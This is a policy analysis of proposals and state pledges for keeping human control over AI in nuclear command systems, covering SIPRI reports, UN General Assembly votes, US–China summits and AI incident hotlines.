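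States have had decades to learn what rivals will tolerate at sea and in the air, but they have little such experience in space. If one state moves a satellite close to another state's satellite without notice, and the approached satellite serves both conventional and nuclear missions, the two states may disagree completely about how serious the act is. Ministries within one government may disagree too. A series of small cyber intrusions may also add up to something the victim treats as an armed attack, and there is no agreement on where that point lies.

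Wan adds that governments are making this worse. Russia has widened the conditions for nuclear use, and in 2022 North Korea adopted a pre-emptive doctrine that allows attacks on non-nuclear states acting with a nuclear power. Other governments keep their thresholds vague on purpose, and their wording covers more acts as the number of ways to attack grows.

Wan mostly recommends dialogue. States would define what strategic stability now means to them, map how a crisis could spread between domains, raise the subject in regional forums, and involve companies such as SpaceX, which has directly affected military operations in Ukraine. They would begin with allies and other like-minded states, which is achievable, but the misunderstandings Wan fears most are between enemies. SIPRI (2026) has continued the work with a November dialogue on the Euro-Atlantic region, in which participants discussed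 how communication channels could reduce the risk.

The most practical proposal is to update existing agreements. In 2021 Norway and Russia revised their agreement on incidents at sea to include remotely operated deep-sea vehicles and a larger area. Wan suggests that Moscow and Washington similarly review their 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities and resume their 2021 discussions about banning cyberattacks on nuclear command. Entanglement would make such a ban difficult to draft. To protect nuclear command, it would have to cover satellites that also guide conventional operations, and a state at war would be reluctant to leave those alone.

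## SIPRI's proposals for governing AI in nuclear forces

A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would leave open what AI a state may put into its own nuclear forces. SIPRI studied that question in a project funded by the German Federal Foreign Office. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, March 2025) surveyed the existing rules. In October, the same three researchers and Lora Saalman published a report that compared national positions and set out proposals. SIPRI also held a two-day expert workshop on the subject.

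### A principle without a list of actions

Governments that have addressed AI in nuclear forces have mostly promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. The March paper explains that this promise was easier to make than others would be, because it makes an unintended launch less likely without requiring any state to change its weapons or strategy.

France, Britain and the United States have promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, but have not said which actions are critical. The October report shows that many could qualify. In the United States, military commands propose, check and select targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, but an executive council advises it and a cabinet committee reviews the targeting strategy. Under Russian doctrine, someone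 has to judge whether a conventional attack is a critical threat. Software could contribute to all of this work, some of which takes place years before a leader has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Broader agreements on military AI do not fill the gap. In March, Su and colleagues compared five documents, including a Chinese position paper and the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 intergovernmental summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Only two of the five call for continuous monitoring of AI systems, and only the Blueprint explicitly mentions attacks on them. All five require compliance with international law, but this adds little for nuclear weapons because the Red Cross already finds it extremely doubtful that anyone could use them lawfully.

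### In the loop, on the loop, judgement and control

Most of the vocabulary comes from the talks on lethal autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. "Meaningful human control" is more demanding. Based on a 2024 UN report on states' views, it might require people to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and to be able to exercise judgement, limit the targets and scale of an attack, change the mission and switch the system off.

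The United States largely avoids the word "control" for conventional weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American diplomats say the aim is for machines to carry out what commanders intend. Defenders of this wording say that "human in the loop" wrongly suggests someone supervising a missile until it hits. But the Pentagon promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

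Britain says that human involvement will depend on the weapon and the circumstances, while France stresses a clear chain of command and responsibility. Pakistan wants national bodies that can investigate violations and provide redress. Russia rejects the notion of "meaningful" control and considers it inappropriate to discuss degrees of human involvement. Some of the resistance probably arises because the word "meaningful" gives outsiders grounds to judge whether a state has enough control.

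Some official statements on human control of nuclear weapons are less firm than they sound. In December 2024 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology was not yet fully understood, a judgement that could change as the technology improves. China accepted human control over nuclear use in 2024, but SIPRI found that it went back to the broader phrase "relevant weapon systems" in a white paper a year later.

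### A president chooses from a ranked list

In a hypothetical case, sensors have confirmed a nuclear attack. A program ranks four possible responses, and a president with six minutes left approves the top-ranked one.

| Standard | What it requires | Does the approval meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Nothing happens until a person approves | Yes, even if the president thinks for two seconds |
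| Human on the loop | A person can stop a system that acts by itself | Yes, the president does more than this |
| Appropriate human judgement | The machine carries out what a commander intends | Probably, unless the ranking shaped the intention |
| Meaningful human control | The person understands the system and can change or stop what it does | Only if the president knows how the program ranks options and has time to ask for others |

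The value of the president's approval depends on where the options came from, though the approval would look the same in either case. American presidents already choose from plans that others have prepared. If officers and lawyers have spent months reviewing each option and the software only sorts them, the choice still rests on a great deal of human work. The algorithm-written menus that Kimball warns of are more worrying, because software would devise the options during the attack. Nobody would have reviewed them, and the president would have no time to find out why the program recommends one over the others.

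The French, British and American wording covers this problem, because a ranking informs the decision. But it leaves unclear whether the person in control is an officer who checks the ranking that day or an engineer who set its criteria a year earlier. A government could settle this with a rule that software may sort options people have reviewed but may not add or remove any. The order of the list could still influence a hurried president, so leaders should also practise with unranked lists.

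### Does the principle legitimise nuclear use?

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of human control. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments have said in closed meetings that promising human control may inadvertently legitimise nuclear strikes ordered by people. This concern helped keep the principle out of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023. The March paper reports a related complaint that talks on reducing nuclear risk make possessing nuclear weapons seem normal and distract from disarmament.

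The worry is reasonable, since a rule about who may order a nuclear strike implies that someone may, but careful drafting can largely address it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution passed that December, demands human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and states that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. It received 118 votes in favour, so many states without nuclear weapons can accept the principle in this form.

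### A number instead of a pledge

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states keep the risk of an inadvertent launch below a measurable limit. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to rely mainly on prescribing safety features for reactors, but by 1986 they had also set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states might keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year.

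Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows how safeguards might catch or miss it. Saltini and Pan give the example of a model that hallucinates a threat. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the model does this once a year, backup systems miss the error once in 1,000 times, officers who check the original data miss it once in 100, and leaders act on it once in 100. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, which is the limit. If the officers instead check against a display that draws on the same model, and miss half the errors, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 per year, fifty times the limit, although the same number of people are in the loop.

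Engineers can record how often a valve fails, but the method also needs inputs that nobody can measure, such as how often a president would act on a false warning. Saltini and Pan concede that it handles human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that pledges are inadequate. Even without exact figures, an event tree is useful because it shows which safeguards depend on the same source.

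However, a limit on accidental launches would not cover the case of the ranked list, which requires a rule about the advice a program gives. The attack in that case was real and the president meant to respond, so there was no accident, even if the program had hidden a less destructive option.

### Two tiers of rules

The March paper recommends two tiers of rules. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, then add measures for particular systems and revise them as technology changes. Su and colleagues prefer this to fixed technical limits, which would soon be out of date and hard to apply to general-purpose models. In 2024, for example, the Chinese military built an intelligence tool from a language model that the American company Meta had made public.

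They consider verification practically impossible. AI may not change how a weapon looks, and even an inspector with access might be unable to tell how much a program had influenced a decision. Lin (2025) also emphasises how hard it is to verify international limits on AI, and recommends that states limit themselves. The proposals in SIPRI's October report therefore depend heavily on what a rival can observe without an inspection.

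### Naming what makes an AI system destabilising

Nuclear-armed states would begin by telling each other which properties of AI systems they find destabilising, much as in the fear mapping that Saltini and Shakirov proposed in 2023. They would then consider each part of the command chain separately. The October report does not list any properties, but likely candidates are software that keeps learning after deployment or that acts faster than anyone can intervene. The March paper proposes that states turn their concerns into red lines for particular command or delivery systems, and coordinate national rules for related systems such as missile defences and undersea sensors.

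The talks themselves would require no verification. Any red lines would, and a rival could confirm few of them from outside.

Resistance would probably come from whichever state leads in a technology, because its rivals would name that technology first. But leading states have fears to discuss too. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines and argued for supplementing them with truck-mounted missiles. Kimball finds that the major nuclear powers have not yet held sustained talks even on how they put human control into practice. SIPRI's researchers suggest a UN study that would invite states to submit their views. This would be easier to start, but governments could give vague answers.

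### Testing standards

Like-minded states could agree on how to test military AI, beginning with uses that affect nuclear decisions. Each would set national standards, and together they would standardise red-teaming methods and could later exchange results. The October report also proposes stricter duties for riskier uses, modelled on the European Union's 2024 AI Act, and a shutdown mechanism like the "kill switch" associated with promises that AI companies made in Seoul that year.

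A national regulator with security clearance could enforce such standards by refusing to approve a system that failed them. Checks between countries would be much harder. According to the March paper, audits of nuclear data will probably stay within each state, or at most within close partnerships such as the one under the 1958 agreement between Britain and the United States, because non-proliferation obligations limit what nuclear weapon states can share.

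The October report cites permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, as a precedent for cooperation. It dates their development to the 1980s, but the United States was already installing them in the 1960s. The comparison is still useful because a state could share a method for testing software without revealing how its own software performed, just as it can explain how a lock works without revealing much about the weapon.

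The shutdown mechanism needs more analysis than the report provides. Officers who switched off a faulty warning program in a crisis would lose some of their information about what was happening, and an enemy might find a way to trigger the shutdown. The mechanism would be safe only if another system could take over immediately.

The most likely opponents are suppliers and military offices under pressure to deliver quickly. Some of those who would use the systems are supportive, though. The Federation of American Scientists cites General Cotton of US Strategic Command, who said in 2024 that research must map the cascading risks of AI.

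### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems

Su and colleagues cite an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal". They believe no such system is in operation yet, so no state would have to give one up. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone comes closest to being one.

The ban would need a precise definition, because even ballistic missiles steer themselves. Negotiators would have to single out machines that decide to launch or choose their own targets. The researchers add that the ban might have to cover all dual-capable platforms, because a state could otherwise call a nuclear-armed drone conventional. This would make the ban much harder to achieve, since it would restrict autonomy in aircraft and missiles that states also want for conventional wars.

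Inspectors could more easily check a rule against putting nuclear warheads on uncrewed aircraft or submarines, because a warhead is a physical object that radiation detectors can help to reveal. Russia would be the most obvious opponent because the rule would forbid Poseidon. The idea has some support in the United States, where members of Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to deny funding for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon.

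The talks on conventional weapons give little reason to expect quick agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records broad support at the UN. But the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a November conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Decisions at the Geneva talks require consensus, so one state can block them.

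### Rules for encounters at sea and elsewhere

Arms control can limit what states do instead of which weapons they own. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on rules for their ships and aircraft operating near each other at sea, and in 1989 they made a similar agreement on dangerous military activities. SIPRI's researchers propose similar procedures for military AI that would build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

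The rules might specify how far an underwater drone must stay from another state's vessels, how it identifies itself and whom to call if it malfunctions. Compliance would be easier to check than under most of the other proposals, because a ship's crew can record what a nearby drone does.

The approach works less well underwater, where missile submarines depend on staying hidden. A navy cannot order its drones to avoid a submarine whose position it does not know, and the submarine's owner will not reveal that position. Navies that hunt submarines would also oppose a minimum distance, since they want to follow their targets closely.

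The October report's two examples show another limit of rules about conduct. In one, Australia, Britain and the United States tested algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. In the other, a Chinese satellite thought to carry AI processors took radar images of an American naval base. An aircraft flies much the same whether or not it uses AI to analyse its sonar data, so a rule about conduct would not restrict the capability that worries China.

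### Hotlines for AI incidents

Moscow and Washington have had a hotline since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on a separate link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest similar bilateral links for operations that involve AI, particularly between India and Pakistan. The March paper also proposes joint data centres and regular talks between armed forces.

A government could use such a link to say that a drone had strayed because its software failed. This would help only if the officers answering could quickly reach people who understood the system, and even those experts might not know the cause. The other side could not check the explanation and might suspect an excuse. It would be more likely to believe the message if the government had regularly sent prompt, accurate reports of minor incidents.

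Both sides could confirm with test calls that the link worked. Few governments would object to the idea in principle, though a military might not want to admit that its system had failed. A hotline would also have been too slow once the Indian missile was approaching Nur Khan in May 2025. It would have been more useful in the hours before, when the two sides could have discussed which targets each considered off limits. They could also have done this over an existing hotline, so the specialists are more useful than the new line.

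### National declarations

SIPRI's researchers want nuclear-armed states to state publicly how they intend to use AI in their nuclear forces and to commit to using it safely. The Security Council could then endorse a joint declaration. The most useful declarations would go beyond general principles and specify, for instance, whether software may devise strike options.

Like the moratorium Saltini proposed in 2023, a declaration would be hard to verify but could give officials a reason to refuse a risky system.

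Some states have resisted a similar idea at the United Nations. In its December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly urged nuclear weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it, including France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026) notes that all the other nuclear-armed states abstained. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader text, which 166 states supported in committee.

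France, Britain and the United States had already promised human control, so their votes do not show that they reject it. They may have objected to the resolution's wording, or to the Assembly making demands about their forces. A Security Council declaration would have to overcome the same resistance, because each of the P5 is a permanent member with a veto.

### Where to negotiate

| Forum | Who takes part | Main obstacle |
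|---|---|---|
| P5 talks | The five nuclear weapon states recognised by the NPT | Little progress since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and four nuclear-armed states are absent |
| NPT conferences | The treaty's members | No agreed outcome at the last three reviews |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 countries | Covers conventional arms, and one state can block a decision |
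| REAIM summits | Dozens of states, with companies and experts | China did not endorse the 2024 Blueprint |
| Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament | Officials from over 40 states, some with nuclear weapons outside the NPT | Informal, and unlikely to reach consensus |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members | Nuclear-armed states opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution |

In March, SIPRI's researchers thought that a standalone forum for AI and nuclear weapons could ultimately be valuable. By October they considered it unrealistic because nuclear-armed states distrust each other and differ so much in their technology. They recommended using the REAIM summits and the US-launched disarmament initiative to develop ideas for smaller or more formal talks.

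The REAIM summits have since become a weaker choice. SIPRI records that the organisers postponed the third summit, which took place in Spain in 2026. Kimball says the process lacks American, Russian and Chinese support and covers too many subjects to deal properly with nuclear weapons. He proposes that states report regularly to a standing group of government experts, but nuclear powers that opposed a request to publish their policies are unlikely to welcome questions about them.

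The United Nations has since started another effort on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that supporters of the treaty banning nuclear weapons are also discussing the subject ahead of the treaty's first review conference. No nuclear-armed state belongs to the treaty, so its members can put pressure on those states but cannot decide how their command systems work.

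Bilateral talks are the most practical place to discuss specific systems, since two rivals can concentrate on the weapons that worry them. The wider forums are better for keeping the subject on the agenda and letting other states contribute.

### Using AI to reduce the risk

The last proposal is that nuclear-armed states work together on uses of AI that lower nuclear risk. The October report gives examples of existing work. American laboratories use AI to help maintain warheads and detect illicit nuclear activity, and Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a program that flags potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. The report also recommends training officials to recognise AI-generated content and studying how the false material of May 2025 could have affected escalation.

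Few of these examples have much to do with the danger of nuclear war, and none is a joint project between rivals. One is a robot that inspects a Chinese nuclear power station. Another is Indian software that helps build missiles and get them past enemy countermeasures, which Pakistan is unlikely to see as reducing risk.

The General Assembly suggests a better candidate in its resolution: using AI to verify disarmament. Rival states could test such software together on commercial satellite images without exposing their command systems. Each could check the results against images it already understood. Governments that do not want their arsenals examined more closely would resist using the software for actual verification, but they would have less reason to oppose a trial.

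Lin also recommends using AI to strengthen human oversight. For the ranked list, a second program could show the president which options the first left out and which assumptions led it to rank one option highest. Developers should train the two programs on different data, as with paired warning models.

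## State pledges of human control, and what the research contributed

Under SIPRI's two-tier plan, every nuclear-armed state would first promise to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Four of the nine, the United States, Britain, France and China, publicly made such promises between 2022 and 2024, though the promises differed.

### The promises of 2022

Britain made the first pledge in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which committed the government to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. In late July, France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference, which was about to open in New York. They promised that people would stay involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision about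 using nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy.

The American Nuclear Posture Review contains almost the same wording. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified version in March 2022 and published the review in October, so officials were probably working on both texts at once. The United States commits to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Including "terminate" is useful because a president who has started a nuclear exchange also needs reliable control to end it.

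"Informing" is the most important word in both texts because it extends the promise of human control to warning and advice. Without it, a government could keep its promise by letting a leader approve a launch on whatever evidence the software supplied.

### A sentence dropped and restored

The United States then tried to get other states to adopt its policy. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the working paper's sentence on nuclear weapons. The version that other governments joined that November omitted the sentence, partly because of the worry about legitimising nuclear use. More than 50 states eventually endorsed the declaration, and the American promise remained in place.

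The sentence on human control reappeared in September 2024, in the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). To meet the earlier objection, the drafters had added that human control was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Britain and the United States. This was the first time a large group of states without nuclear weapons had accepted the wording. China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint.

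### Biden and Xi in Lima

Two months later China accepted a shorter version. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as the UN General Assembly later quoted it. Each government included the point in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement.

The Lima statement is narrower than many summaries of the meeting imply. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. China could use a machine-learning model to judge whether an attack was under way, and other software to transmit the order, without breaking its pledge, as long as a person made the decision in between. The United States had already promised more in 2022, so the statement was new mainly because China joined it.

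Congress strengthened the American promise a month later. The defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Only Congress can repeal the act, whereas a president can let a summit statement lapse by ignoring it. However, the act is a statement of policy and does not specify which software would violate it.

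| Date | Text | States behind it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | British defence AI strategy | Britain | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders |
| July 2022 | NPT working paper | France, Britain, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use |
| October 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review | United States | The same, for both starting and ending nuclear use |
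| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint | About 60 states, including these three | The same as the working paper |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/23 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Whole nuclear command systems |

### Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

In its resolution, the General Assembly takes note of affirmations by the four states above and urges others to make similar ones. Russia's nearest equivalent is a remark by its missile commander, Sergei Karakayev, that replacing people in the decision is "currently impractical". According to RSIS, a research school in Singapore, Russia objected when the Assembly took up the subject, saying that discussion there was premature until the nuclear weapon states had discussed it among themselves. Talks among those states have made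 little progress, so Russia's condition postpones the matter indefinitely.

India's 2003 nuclear doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation. That amounts to human control over the decision, but the doctrine was written long before machine learning was a concern and doesn't address the use of software to inform those leaders. India abstained on the resolution.

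Pakistan also abstained, giving two reasons that are in some tension. It complained that the resolution was too narrow because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems, a point that the fighting of May 2025 supports. It also complained that the text ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run these systems and how much they disclose. A government could use this second argument to resist almost any request for openness.

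Israel voted against. A pledge about its nuclear command would confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so neither the vote nor the lack of a pledge shows what role Israel gives to AI.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces is close to the opposite of the pledge. It gives Kim Jong Un sole power to decide on nuclear use, but if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately". This may mean that officers would carry out standing orders, and nothing suggests that North Korea has a computer able to launch by itself. But the law provides for a strike without a new decision by the leader, who might be dead or out of contact. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system for the same situation.

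### The vote of December 2025

The resolution was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association. It is not binding, but it goes further than any of the national pledges. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including the whole network of sensors, computers and links, whether or not they use AI. It also asked nuclear weapon states to declare that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry out such policies.

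All four states with pledges withheld their support from the resolution. France, Britain and the United States explained that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. The resolution does mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification. The explanation is consistent with the pledges, which never ruled out AI in nuclear command. It also shows how much room the four want to leave for AI there.

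Besides the six nuclear-armed states, only Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, while 44 states abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* also records the vote on a broader text about military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 on the same day. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed both texts. France and Britain neither opposed the broader one nor abstained, so their objection was to the nuclear text in particular. An American delegate warned that the broader resolution could lead to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

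The votes left the existing pledges in place but showed that the states that had made those pledges were unwilling to let the Assembly expand them. The Assembly put the subject on its 2026 agenda, which gives those states another chance to propose wording they could accept.

RSIS sees more value in the resolution. It argues that the Assembly has created expectations about responsible conduct and a place where governments can gradually develop shared rules. Nuclear-armed states will now have to explain their positions whenever the item comes up, and outsiders learned something about those states' aims even from the explanations given in 2025. But most of the debate so far has been about wording, and RSIS acknowledges that governments still have to settle what control and oversight would mean in practice.

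### The conferences of 2026

The next NPT review conference opened in New York in the spring of 2026. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) mentioned reports of an emerging consensus on AI at the conference and suggested that a renewed pledge by the American and Chinese presidents could strengthen it. The conference ended without an agreed outcome, so any consensus on AI produced no commitment.

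The REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February had also gone worse than the previous one. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not. The American refusal was new. It left American promises intact but made REAIM a weaker forum for getting other states to make the same promises.

States without nuclear weapons have become more willing to call for human control of them. On 4 December the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons had ended a week-long conference by calling on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The call does not bind those states, but it suggests that some of the governments most committed to abolition now worry less that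 endorsing human control would legitimise nuclear weapons.

### Trump and Xi in Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington on 24 September. In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (5 November 2026), Lora Saalman and Fei Su describe the September meeting as a marked departure from the two countries' earlier contacts on AI. The leaders agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and set a November 2026 deadline for a follow-on technical dialogue.

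Saalman and Su emphasise that Trump and Xi held dedicated summits, whereas Biden met Xi on the sidelines of Asia-Pacific summits in 2023 and 2024. In September, Xi travelled straight to Washington although the UN General Assembly was in session in New York. Because China usually stresses its support for the UN, Saalman and Su read this as a strong sign of how much Xi values direct talks.

Officials from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry had dominated the earlier meetings, but in 2026 the US Treasury secretary, a Chinese vice premier and trade officials from both sides took prominent parts, and heads of technology companies attended the state dinners. Saalman and Su think this allowed the leaders to address more concrete mechanisms for AI. The change has a drawback for nuclear policy, because trade officials and company heads know how a commercial model might go wrong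 but do not run nuclear forces. The diplomats who had negotiated the Lima sentence also had a smaller share of the discussion.

The results that Saalman and Su put first include no promise about nuclear use. Chatham House had suggested in May that the two presidents reaffirm the Lima statement and perhaps go beyond it, for example by discussing how to handle AI errors during an escalating crisis. Judging by the results, the summits gave the two countries a new way to talk about such errors but did not change the wording of Biden and Xi's nuclear pledge.

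In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without arms control-style negotiations. They also wanted each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled. Such a dialogue might survive a political quarrel better than a formal negotiation, but it would be unlikely to define which nuclear functions need human control.

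The hotline will help only if someone answers it. In 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests that the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident. China had also suspended several military dialogues in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. A line for reporting technical faults may be easier to use, because the caller can describe an accident without discussing who is to blame for a crisis. That advantage would disappear if the fault had damaged the other side's forces.

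### Citations and borrowed ideas

The institutes' work could have contributed to these pledges, but official texts rarely refer to it. The General Assembly's resolution cites no research institute, and UN resolutions hardly ever do. The resolution's preamble does mention hallucinations, automation bias and shorter response times, all themes of the ELN's 2023 study. SIPRI had discussed automation bias and time pressure in 2020.

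Many other researchers had described the same dangers, so the overlap in ideas does not show where the resolution's ideas came from. When an RSIS commentary explains why AI in nuclear command is risky, it links to the Federation of American Scientists, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Arms Control Association, but to nothing by SIPRI or the ELN. One commentary is weak evidence of what diplomats read, but a diplomat drafting the resolution could have learned everything in its preamble without reading a European study.

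Any influence the research had is easier to trace in a British parliamentary report, because committees have to show their evidence. In December 2023 the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command. This was close to the moratorium Alice Saltini had proposed in July and November, but stricter in one respect, since Saltini wanted to pause only the riskiest models. The ELN published its full study only weeks before the Lords report, too late to have shaped much of it, but the July commentary was available while the committee was still working.

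Even a direct citation in such a report would show only that legislators had found the research useful. The committee advises the government and cannot bind it. Ministers did not adopt the prohibition, which was the most specific nuclear recommendation that British legislators made. Britain kept to its 2022 formula, and two years later it voted against the UN resolution because the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command.

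### What government money shows

Several governments have paid for this research, which suggests that officials wanted it. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the ELN's 2023 study, and the German Federal Foreign Office funded both the ELN's guardrails framework and SIPRI's project on governance. Funding is stronger evidence than a footnote that officials had contact with the research, because a ministry that pays for a report is likely to read it and its staff may attend the workshops.

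The American case is poor evidence that the research changed a ministry's thinking, because the United States had already promised human control when its State Department paid the ELN to study it. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an official of the bureau that had funded the study, by then renamed, publicly called on China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment. The money may have helped to spread an existing policy. If so, the government mainly influenced the ELN rather than the reverse, although the study could still have made the American argument more persuasive abroad because it came from an independent European network.

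Germany's case is different because it has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear pledge to defend. It can use research to prepare its diplomats for talks with nuclear-armed states. The funding may well have affected what those diplomats propose, but the nuclear-armed states decide whether to accept their proposals.

### Who was in the room

SIPRI has good access to diplomats. It lists an official from the Swedish foreign ministry and Chris King, head of the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN disarmament office, among the speakers at its October 2026 event with Sweden's UN mission. It held two more events that month, one with the Netherlands on space and nuclear weapons and one with Germany on the military AI industry.

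The list of speakers also shows the limits of this access. Most of the governments represented were from European states without nuclear weapons. Britain was the only nuclear-armed state to supply a speaker, for the event on industry and humanitarian law. SIPRI's workshop in Stockholm a year earlier drew participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, although SIPRI does not say how many were officials. Participants can take ideas home from a closed meeting without leaving a public record, so such influence would be hard to detect even if it were considerable.

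American institutes have similar access. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research in Washington, where Senator Edward Markey and Representative Donald Bacon also gave their views. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists clear limits on AI in launch-related functions as one policy option. Markey had already sponsored the 2023 bill against autonomous nuclear launches, so his interest came before the meeting, and the same may be true of many officials who accept an invitation from SIPRI.

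### What the dates allow

The ELN's 2023 study cannot have caused the pledges of 2022. SIPRI's volumes of 2019 and 2020 came early enough to have contributed, and its 2020 report called for people to be the only link between warning and launch systems. But there was a more direct source. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only people can authorise nuclear use. It suggested doing so in the next Nuclear Posture Review and seeking similar commitments from Russia and China.

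The government then followed the recommendation almost exactly, putting the affirmation in the 2022 review, calling for Chinese and Russian statements, and obtaining one from China in Lima. This sequence explains the pledges better than any European study does, because the recommendation came from an official American body and specified both the document and the states to approach. The commission's staff could have read SIPRI's volumes, so an indirect contribution is possible, but the commission described human authorisation as existing policy, which the government did not need SIPRI to identify.

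The closest personal link between the research and American policy is Michael Horowitz, who contributed to SIPRI's 2019 volume and began leading the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy in 2022. But he was already a specialist on military AI when SIPRI invited his contribution, and would have brought much the same knowledge to the Pentagon without writing for SIPRI.

The Lima statement came a year after the ELN study, and Saltini had recommended that the United States and China hold talks on human control. American officials had already been asking for a Chinese pledge by then. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been discussing military AI in unofficial talks since 2019. Those meetings were more directly connected to the two governments than a study that compared five countries.

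### The hotline

The hotline that the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 looks like the strongest case for the research having influenced policy. Su, Saalman and two colleagues had proposed bilateral links for incidents involving AI in October 2025. Su and Saalman then wrote SIPRI's analysis of the summit, so they were assessing an outcome that resembled their own proposal.

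The resemblance is only partial. SIPRI's researchers were concerned with military operations that involve AI, and named India and Pakistan as the pair most in need of a link. Trump and Xi agreed on a line for AI incidents at a summit where trade and commercial AI were major topics. Such an incident could be a military accident, but it could equally be a cyberattack by a commercial model, such as the OpenAI breach Nikita Gryazin wrote about in July. Recent failures of that kind may have done more to persuade the two governments than a report on nuclear weapons.

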